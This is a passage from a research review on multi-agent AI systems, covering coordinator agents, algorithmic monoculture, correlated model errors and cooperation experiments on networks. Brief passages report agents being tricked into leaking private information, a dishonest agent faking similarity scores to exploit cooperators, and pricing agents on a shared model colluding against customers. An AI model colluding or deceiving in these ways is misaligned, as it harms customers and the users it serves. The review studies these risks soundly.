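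The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but not the testing and fixing, so the adjustment cannot prove that these behaviours caused the gain. The explanation is also weaker in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where testing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. In that task, a safety lead alone added less than 2 points, while a lead and a document together added 8.5. All the models were Anthropic's.

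A central agent can still help catch mistakes if it checks everyone's work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements in which the error rate was 17.2 times that of a single agent when agents worked independently, and 4.4 times when they were centrally coordinated. On those figures, a central checker removes many errors, but a single agent working alone makes fewer.

### What the comparisons isolate

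Each comparison in these two studies uses the same model throughout and changes only how the agents are arranged. Sixteen separate Opus 5 agents depend on Anthropic just as much as one Opus 5 coordinator. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a market with one dominant AI firm works better than one with several. A small firm could run a coordinator for a clinic, and a dominant firm could sell a separate assistant to every patient. Who controls the platforms on which agents meet is also a separate question.

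Identical agents may also run into problems that a mixed team would avoid. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), for example, copies of one model all crowded onto one service and left another idle.

The experiments also don't show which norms would develop over time, because each run started afresh and agents could not learn from earlier runs whom to trust or whose turn it was to give way. The scenarios in *Worse Together* left room for useful compromises, and a team may do worse still where agents' goals are incompatible. Paliskara and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) for the finding that such agents can readily escalate into a "turf war".

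### The price of a coordinator

A coordinator has to decide how much each user counts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action that maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N

within set rules on authority and privacy, where U₁ is the first user's payoff and w₁ is the weight that the coordinator gives it. Suppose it counts Anna w times as much as Ben in the table-booking dilemma. Booking one table each is worth 3w + 3, and holding spare tables for Anna alone is worth 4w + 1. The second is larger if w is above 2. A coordinator that favours Anna strongly enough will therefore cheat Ben on her behalf, and Ben has no agent of his own to object.

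Treating users equally can still produce unequal results. The compute budget plan that finishes Nadia's tests and half of Viktor's experiments gives Omar and Rosa nothing. It also relies on Rosa to say honestly that she can wait. If she knew that a coordinator ranked jobs by urgency, she would have a reason to call her build urgent. The research did not test how well a coordinator handles users who exaggerate.

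Yang and colleagues tested 26 current models and found that they make mistakes when serving several users, even when somebody else has set the priorities. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94% of instructions correctly when users agreed and 87% when they conflicted. The best model at arranging meetings, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80% of the time. A coordinator also holds information that some of its users should not see. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests, some of which were attempts to trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything private, but scored only 60 out of 100 for helping people who were entitled to an answer.

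A coordinator's mistakes can affect every user at once. If Anna's own assistant misreads her calendar, she may miss dinner, but if a coordinator applies the wrong date to a group booking, the whole group is left without a table. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of tasks, because the correct information could reach its destination by another route. Hierarchical teams, and teams that passed work along a chain, completed about 3%. A coordinator that handles everything itself has no such messages to corrupt, but if it makes a mistake, its users have no other route to the correct information.

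## The view that shared models make agents too alike

A coordinator can send Anna to the early sitting and Ben to the late one because it makes both choices. But two separate assistants running on the same model may reason the same way and both pick the early sitting. In this section the hub is a shared model, and critics see monoculture as its danger.

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "monoculture collapse" as one of six ways in which groups of agents fail. It happens because agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

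### A better algorithm with worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one candidate from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a slightly more accurate algorithm. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms buy the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

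Suppose that three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to whichever firm hires them. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm can expect to hire a candidate of this value:

| Your choice | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
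|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both do better if neither buys it. If a shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas if each firm uses its own recruiter, the second may hire the candidate the first wrongly passed over. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time if both use recruiters.

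The loss in this example is only about 0.1%, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in one of their examples, a much smaller loss in another, and no loss under some models of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

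Individual applicants may still be worse off. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes, but applying to more firms helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had judged independently.

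### Agreeing without trying

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, use the term "coordinated divergence" for tasks in which agents do well only by choosing differently from one another. The congestion game is a simple case, and hiring can be another. In their example, two firms' agents screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive, and each agent reads either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. When the agents read different sources, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% when they read the same source and make the same mistakes.

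Ballestero and colleagues tested how well agents manage such tasks by asking 301 people and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other things. Some participants could give any valid answer, some were rewarded only if they matched another participant, and the rest only if they differed from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
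|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures what Ballestero and colleagues call primary monoculture, which is how much agents agree when they have no reason to. The change from that column to the others measures strategic monoculture, in which agents adjust how alike they are to suit the game. The models adjusted in the right direction, but they started out so similar that they remained worse than people at differing. All 16 models collided with their own copies more often than people collided with one another, though the rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B.

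The models could produce varied answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model chose the same answer only 12% of the time. The models also understood the task, since they usually wrote in their reasoning that they should pick an obscure answer. But two copies can reason their way to the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered the collision rate by only 2 percentage points.

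These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves and did not let them communicate. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the standard game-theoretic benchmark, which in the congestion game means tossing a coin. When players did better by choosing differently from each other, several small open models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

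In the two-option congestion game, two copies of a model that choose with the same probabilities cannot do better than tossing coins. If a model's copies do better, they must be using some difference between them, perhaps their positions as player 1 and player 2.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Takahiro Ezaki and colleagues measured the losses from such collisions in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent has one job, which either of two servers can process. Server A has recovered from a breakdown, but an outdated status report still lists it as unavailable. In the last round before the deadline, nine jobs remain, and server A can take six and server B two. All nine agents see the same record of a request that A has just served, which shows that A works again.

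If m agents choose A and b choose B, they complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Seven agents at A and two at B would complete 6 + 2 = 8, the maximum. When all nine agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, they all chose A and completed 6 + 0 = 6, while B stood idle.

Self-interest does not explain this result. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B. But if all nine follow this reasoning and switch to B, they complete only two jobs. They need a way to split up. If each agent independently chose A with probability 0.74, they would complete 7.40 jobs on average, the highest average possible when all agents use the same probability.

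None of the five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested reached 7.40. Four of them sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9.

The researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one.

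| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

In a related test, Sol agents with a number below 0.7 never chose B, while those with a higher number chose it two-thirds of the time. Giving every agent in a group the same number could therefore send most of them to B, while giving them different numbers spread them across both servers. Across all groups, Sol agents chose A about as often with common numbers (160 of 216 choices) as with different ones (158), so a developer who tested one agent at a time would have seen almost no difference.

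Haiku and Luna made little or no use of the numbers until they had instructions. When a rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied by chance. A coordinator could avoid that loss by assigning the jobs itself.

Crowding onto A also does no harm if A has enough capacity. With only six jobs left, A could process them all, and with two rounds left it could process up to twelve. In both cases, Ezaki and colleagues found that Haiku and Luna agents who had seen the record lost no jobs by crowding onto it.

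Real users' assistants have different instructions and memories, which might lead them to make different choices, as the numbers did, but only if the agents base their choices on those differences. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents had to choose different targets, and some had a public label such as "Leader" or "Follower". With the models' randomness set to zero, agents never completed the task, with or without labels. The labels identified the agents but didn't specify which target each should take, so the agents kept choosing the same one.

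### Errors that do not average out

Similar agents can also weaken a market that relies on combining many opinions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each trader's action into two parts. One responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The other is a remainder that the gap does not explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend. If each trader's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the average of N traders' remainders has variance

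(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part divided by N shrinks as traders join the market, but ρσ² stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies that ρ is about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance if independent | Variance if ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

With independent traders, going from 10 to 100 removes nine-tenths of the remaining variance. With correlated traders, it removes less than a tenth.

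Copies of a single model can be even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of copies that answered the same forecasting questions. With this value, the formula shows that ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

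Whether correlation hurts a market also depends on the information traders share. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini Flash model, using one model per market. When agents had accurate information about the asset's true value, prices followed it more closely as the share of agents rose, because the agents all pushed the price in the right direction.

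The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the information overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. In markets made up entirely of these agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with the misleading ones.

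This result does not show how much of the damage came from sharing a model, because all the agents also read the same comments. A market of agents running on different models might have failed in the same way if the agents had all believed the comments. Separating the two causes would require a market with a mix of models, or one where agents read different comments.

### More providers, not always more variety

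Ross and colleagues doubt that using models from several companies would be enough to keep agents from being too alike. They compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios and found that the remainders of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same provider did not significantly predict this correlation (p = 0.39 or 0.28, depending on the measure of capability).

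Seven models form only 21 pairs, and these overlap because each model appears in six of them. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. A test with three same-provider pairs could easily miss a real effect.

Larger samples do show an effect of the company that makes the model. Kim and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. This agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, company mattered more than accuracy. Coming from the same company added almost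 7 points, and sharing an architecture added almost 8.

More providers therefore probably bring some variety, but less than you would expect from their number. Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even if different companies built them. A later section discusses why this matters for policies that rely on provider diversity.

Variety may need to be measured directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare the text of 38 models. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers take up less space when compressed together than separately. After adjusting for length and the mix of characters, they found that pairs with less similar patterns shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this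 measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

### When being alike helps

Similarity hurts agents in a congestion game but helps them in a matching game, as it did in the naming experiment. Sinishaw and colleagues also found that most models beat the benchmark when playing copies of themselves in matching games, stag hunts and public goods games. But in larger groups, when four to six agents formed two teams and each had three options, most of the open models fell below the benchmark.

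The prisoner's dilemma is less straightforward, because two agents that always decide alike may both cooperate or both defect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play one-shot versions of four social dilemmas against one another and against their own copies. Apart from the older GPT-4o, the models almost always defected, so copies usually made the same choice but did worse than if both had cooperated.

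An agent that knows about the similarity has a reason to cooperate. Suppose it believes the other agent will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s on average. Defecting earns 2, because the other agent defects either way. Cooperation is better if s is above one half. If the other agent would otherwise do the opposite, cooperating earns the same average, but defecting earns 2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 2s, so cooperation is better only if s is above three quarters.

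Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice does not affect the other agent, and defecting earns more whatever the other agent does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond to a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, usually on causal grounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

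Similarity could therefore support cooperation between agents with no shared history. When Kundu and colleagues based the scores on how often two models gave the same answers to moral or personality questions, the agents gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have added. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents gained about 80% by signing contracts, 70% by delegating to a mediator and 59% by playing repeatedly. The two studies' figures are only roughly comparable because the models and games differed.

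The agents' trust in the scores was often misplaced. Cooperation barely depended on what the score measured, and Gemini and Claude models cooperated even when the score came from random coin tosses. A dishonest agent could exploit this trust by faking a high score and then defecting. When models judged their similarity to others themselves, they tended to overestimate it. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

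Even genuine cooperation may harm outsiders. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns that agents might collude against them. If several shops' pricing agents recognised that they ran on the same model, each could keep its prices high, expecting the others to do the same. The shops would escape their prisoner's dilemma, but their customers would pay higher prices.

The effect of a shared model therefore depends on the game, and the same agents may play several. Anna's and Ben's assistants should use the same date format but avoid choosing the same busy sitting. Making their model more random would help them choose different sittings but make them less likely to agree on a format, because Ballestero and colleagues found that higher randomness settings reduced agreement whether agents were rewarded for matching or for differing. Giving each agent a different private number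 might avoid this trade-off if agents ignored the numbers whenever matching was rewarded, but the server experiment tested them only where agents needed to spread out.

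## Whether AI agents copy successful neighbours

In the simulations where hubs protect cooperation, agents tend to copy richer neighbours. The mathematical conditions for cooperation on linked stars also require a preference for copying high earners, though a slight one is enough. If agents ignore what their neighbours earn, having many hubs in the network may not help cooperation. Researchers tested whether people copy high earners long before language models could play such games.

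### Students on two networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools. They placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and the other 604 on an unequal network, where a few students had as many as 16 neighbours and others had only two. In each round, students chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. A cooperator earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earned 10, and neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour. Dividing these payoffs by 7 gives the simplified game with T = 1.43 and S = 0, for which the copying simulations predict plenty of cooperation, especially on networks with hubs.

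Cooperation started at around 60% on both networks, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. The two curves were nearly identical.

The neighbours' choices predicted what the students did next, but differences in earnings did not, even though the students could see what their neighbours had earned. A student who had just cooperated was more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too, but one who had just defected usually defected again whatever the neighbours did. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation.

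The screen showed earnings per link, so a student next to a hub could not see the hub's total earnings, which give hubs their advantage in the simulations. But on the lattice everyone had four links, so earnings per link ranked neighbours in the same order as total earnings, and students there also ignored earnings. The experiment also had too few hubs to show reliably whether well-connected students behaved differently.

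### Why the network drops out

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, worked out what moody conditional cooperation implies for whole populations. They took their numbers from an earlier lattice experiment. If a share x of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round, the player now cooperates with probability

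0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating, and 0.15 − 0.10x after defecting.

If half of a player's neighbours cooperated, these probabilities are 0.69 and 0.10, whether the player is a hub with eight cooperators among 16 neighbours or has one cooperator among two. The rule depends on the share of neighbours who cooperate rather than the number, so having more neighbours gives a player's behaviour no extra protection.

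Suppose everyone follows this rule and each neighbourhood resembles the population. If a share x cooperates in one round, the share in the next is

x(0.38 + 0.62x) + (1 − x)(0.15 − 0.10x) = 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x²

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 49%, 38% and 31% over the next three rounds, and settles at about 21%. Real groups also contain some people who nearly always cooperate and others who nearly always defect. When Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues added both types to simulations of 10,000 players, the level of cooperation was the same on a lattice, a random network and a Barabási–Albert network. It also matched the prediction for a population with no network.

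Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked what kind of learning could produce such moody players. They simulated players who adjusted the numbers in the rule in several ways. When players copied others who earned more, the final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network, and the hubs' behaviour tended to spread on scale-free networks. But the groups of cooperators around hubs broke up if players sometimes copied by mistake.

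Only reinforcement learning reproduced the experimental results. A reinforcement learner repeats choices that met its aspiration level and avoids those that fell short, regardless of what others earn. When players' aspiration level was between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30% of choices were cooperative on every network.

### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found that a fixed network can help sustain cooperation. They put 109 Yale students on small rings with two neighbours each, in a game where cooperating gave each neighbour six times what it cost. Over 50 rounds, cooperation held steady when the students kept their positions and declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round.

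A second experiment, with 1,163 people online, varied the number of neighbours and the benefit. Cooperation was stable if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, was greater than the number of neighbours, k, and decayed otherwise. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the same condition for agents that tend to copy successful neighbours, so the result is consistent with people copying but does not establish that they did.

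The participants need not have been copying successful neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour. With two neighbours and a benefit of 60, a cooperator paid 20 points and got 60 back from a single cooperating neighbour. With six neighbours and a benefit of 20, a cooperator paid 60 and needed three cooperating neighbours to break even. Whenever the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) exceeds the number of neighbours (k), one cooperating neighbour is enough to avoid a loss. Rand and colleagues note that people who cooperate as long as it leaves them no worse off could therefore produce the same pattern. Reinforcement learning can also produce it. In the simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, fixed neighbours raised cooperation when b/c was 6 and k was 2, but not when b/c was 2.

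That result also counts against a suggestion by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues that networks might make no difference under any rule that ignores neighbours' earnings. Cooperation does depend on the network under some of these rules, although they don't let a hub's poorer neighbours copy it because it earns more.

The Spanish experiment is still hard to reconcile with Rand and colleagues' condition. A generalised version of the condition gives the experiment's game a ratio of 5.67, well above the average number of neighbours on either network, so cooperation should have lasted. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment ran only once on each network, which yields two independent observations however many students took part, and that teenagers may have experimented more than older players. Their condition fits better with the results of Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion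 in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, because the benefit in that game was too small for the number of neighbours. Suri and Watts arranged groups of 24 people in five different networks and found that the choice of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

Every network in the experiments of Rand and colleagues was a ring on which all players had the same number of neighbours, so the results provide no evidence about the effect of hubs. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), a theoretical paper, counts four experiments with at least 100 people on fixed, sparse networks and reports that the participants did not imitate better-performing neighbours.

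The experiments restricted players in two ways that most software agents would not face. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, whereas a purchasing agent can keep its agreement with one supplier and break its agreement with another. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* reports that letting people decide separately for each neighbour increases cooperation on fixed networks. Players also could not leave their neighbours. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, list among the main experimental findings that cooperation can last when the network can change.

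### Language models in the same experiments

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024, later published in *PLOS ONE*), Han, Battu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions from the ring experiments and told them to pretend to be human. With two neighbours and a benefit six times the cost, GPT-4 agents cooperated more when they met random partners than when they stayed on the ring, the reverse of what people did. GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about half the time in nearly every condition and often settled into alternating between the two choices.

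Each agent's prompt included how many points its neighbours had gained. Defectors earned more than cooperators in both models' populations, so agents that copied high earners would have tended to drift towards defection. Yet many agents kept cooperating, and among GPT-4 agents cooperators were the clear majority. GPT-4 did respond to its neighbours' choices. In a separate test, it began with four cooperating neighbours, and its own cooperation fell almost to zero after the researchers replaced three of them with defectors.

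This early result comes from models that are now far behind the leading ones. The models were told to imitate a human, so it is hard to say how they would have played as agents with their own goals. The experiment also included no hubs.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran the Spanish experiment, including its hubs, with language models in place of the students (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*). They called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows average cooperation over all rounds for the students and for agents running on a Llama 4 model. In the reshuffled versions, players kept the same number of neighbours but met new ones each round.

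| | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Unequal network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29% | 24% |
| Unequal network, reshuffled | 32% | 36% |

With fixed neighbours, hubs made as little difference to cooperation among the agents as they had among the students. The researchers chose Llama 4 from nine open models because its behaviour on the lattice was closest to the students', so the similar levels of cooperation there are partly a result of that choice. The small difference in cooperation between the lattice and the network with hubs is better evidence that the agents resemble the students, because the researchers did not select for it. Other models cooperated at very different rates on the lattice and might respond differently to hubs.

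The agents reached these levels of cooperation by following a different rule from the students. Like the students, they took account of how many neighbours had cooperated, but they often reacted more sharply, and on the lattice their response after defecting went in the opposite direction. Individual rates of cooperation on the lattice also varied less than half as much among agents as among students. A model of moody students therefore cannot simply be applied to software agents, even when the agents cooperate as much as students do.

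Agents in Qiu's *NetworkGames* could not copy successful neighbours because they saw only their own earnings. Those running on LLaMA cooperated slightly less on a network with hubs. In naming games, which the next section covers, agents mostly choose what they expect their partners to choose. Each of these experiments used particular prompts and mostly small or old models, so a capable agent told to earn as much as possible might well copy its richest neighbour. Nobody seems to have tested this on a network with hubs.

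### When the experimenter does the copying

The results differ when researchers build copying into the experiment. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, placed 50 GPT-4o agents on several kinds of network to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's strategy was a prompt written in English, French or Hindi. Strategies replicated and mutated over 100 generations.

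Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, and was highest on scale-free networks, as Santos and Pacheco would have predicted. Cooperation swung between extremes on the star and on the complete network, where every agent is linked to every other. Only on these two networks were more cooperative agents not more successful. The study describes both as centralised, but a complete network has no hub, so a dominant hub cannot be the whole explanation. In both networks, any agent is at most two steps from any other, so if strategies replicate along links, a mutation can spread through the network before much resistance builds up.

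The language of the prompts also mattered. Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection and those in French were the most volatile, although the game was the same. This effect does not arise with mathematical strategies, which are the same in every language.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents played the diner's dilemma, a group game in which each person is tempted to order the expensive dish because everyone splits the bill. The language model was given a description of its strategy, such as cooperating and punishing those who do not, and followed it with 100% accuracy when choosing whether to cooperate. A separate imitation rule then compared agents in pairs and replaced less successful strategies. The results matched an older mathematical model of punishment, as one would expect if the imitation rule determines the outcome and the language model only follows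 its assigned strategy.

These experiments show that the graph results can hold when strategies are written in ordinary language and a model has to interpret them, but not that the agents would choose on their own to copy anyone.

### A hub and its leaves learn different norms

Agents can also learn from their own rewards, as reinforcement learners do. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten such agents on a game in which one agent can give up some reward to give another a larger one. Partners were matched at random, regardless of the network. Each agent rated every other agent and gossiped by sharing its ratings with its network neighbours. Agents learned how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. Training also pulled each agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours'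 ratings, but no agent copied another's strategy.

When every agent was linked to every other, all ten learned the same odd norm. They tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. On a scale-free network, the hub learned something similar, while the leaves learned to cooperate except after a round of mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time.

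Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how much gossip each agent receives. The hub receives gossip from so many sources that its situation is much like that of an agent in the fully linked group, whereas a leaf has little information beyond its own experience and what it gets from a few neighbours. If that is right, a hub can develop a different norm from everyone else because of its position, and the leaves need not adopt it. When agents instead copy successful neighbours, everyone in a star ends up with the same behaviour.

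Cooperation was nevertheless highest on the scale-free network. Song and colleagues take this as support for the idea that hubs anchor cooperation, and cite Santos and Pacheco. But the mechanism cannot be the one Santos and Pacheco described, because the hub played only as many games as its position in a random draw gave it, and other agents did not imitate it for earning more. Song and colleagues themselves describe the leaves as having learned the more cooperative behaviour.

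In another of their tests, a hub did spread cooperation. They put one trained agent among nine that defected against anyone without a good reputation. The trained agent cooperated until its reputation was good enough for the others to cooperate with it, and then rated them well in return. When the trained agent was the hub, its ratings quickly reached the whole group, and the other agents began to cooperate among themselves. Hubs may therefore matter to AI agents as sources of information about whom to trust, even if no agent copies a richer one. A hub that spread false ratings would presumably reach just as many agents. This evidence comes from ten agents in a simple game.

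### Two routes by which copying can enter

An agent may imitate others whose choices and earnings appear in its context, the text a model is given when it makes a decision. The ring experiment with GPT-4 showed little sign of this. People may also do the copying, even if the agents have no information about one another. For example, a developer may keep the version of an agent that closed the most profitable deals and retire the rest, or a shop owner may switch to the software that worked for a competitor.

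Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied something close to the second route. Agents could give resources to one another and see how their peers had recently behaved, and strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Over the generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative, and GPT-4o agents converged on mutual defection. All agents in a population ran on the same model, but Vallinder and Hughes note that mixed populations are far more likely in practice.

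Later work makes the GPT-4o result look less like a fixed trait of the model. In the ICML study, the same model sustained cooperation for 100 generations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which extends an earlier benchmark by Willis and colleagues to four newer models, reports that the benchmark found consistent cooperative biases in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The studies used different games and selection methods, and these differences evidently can determine whether selection for success erodes cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated developers who adapt their models over time to whatever succeeds, and found that cooperation could survive this when agents had contracts or mediators.

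The graph results would apply most directly to the first route, where each agent would have its own behaviour and earnings, and behaviour would spread along the links between agents that deal with one another. The second route favours high earners, which the first does not seem to do, but its spread usually doesn't depend on those links. A developer can compare every copy of an agent at once and replace them all on the same day, so a strategy can spread from any agent to any other.

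That difference can reverse the outcome. In the earlier example of two hubs with 20 leaves each, the defecting hub earned more than the cooperating one at the start but far less three rounds later, because the leaves had copied their hubs. A developer who compared the hubs at the start would install the defecting version everywhere, leaving no cooperators to learn from. One who waited three rounds would choose the cooperating version. But if the leaves belonged to other firms and never changed their behaviour, the defecting hub would keep earning more, so waiting would not change the developer's choice.

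The leaves do not have to copy, though, as long as they treat a cheat worse than an honest partner. Suppose that each leaf deals only with its hub and follows the rule that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used for people. If the hub always cooperates, a leaf that cooperates once keeps cooperating, and a defecting leaf has a 5% chance of switching to cooperation in each round. In the long run all 20 leaves cooperate and the hub earns 20. If the hub always defects, each leaf cooperates about 19% of the time and the hub earns roughly 6. A patient developer would again keep the honest version. The figures are only illustrative, because the rule comes from people with several neighbours each and language models follow other rules. But they suggest that hubs could protect cooperation if their partners reciprocate and their owners select for long-run profit.

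On the second route, the graph results would hold only if owners looked mainly at the firms their agents deal with and judged them by total earnings. A supplier that adopts its largest customer's purchasing software fits that description. A shop that copies the best-selling shop on a platform fits it less well, because the two may never trade with each other. The relevant network is then the one through which owners learn of each other's success. If a platform publishes a ranking of sellers, every owner can see the same few leaders, who become hubs for learning even if their agents have few partners.

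## Whether centralised networks settle on one norm or several

In the most detailed experiment on the question, language-model agents on centralised networks kept more competing conventions than agents on decentralised ones. This is puzzling because one would expect agents that all deal with the same hub to pick up the same habits. Much of the puzzle comes from the word "centralised", which can describe a network with a few very busy agents or one made of tight groups joined by a few bridges.

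### The naming game

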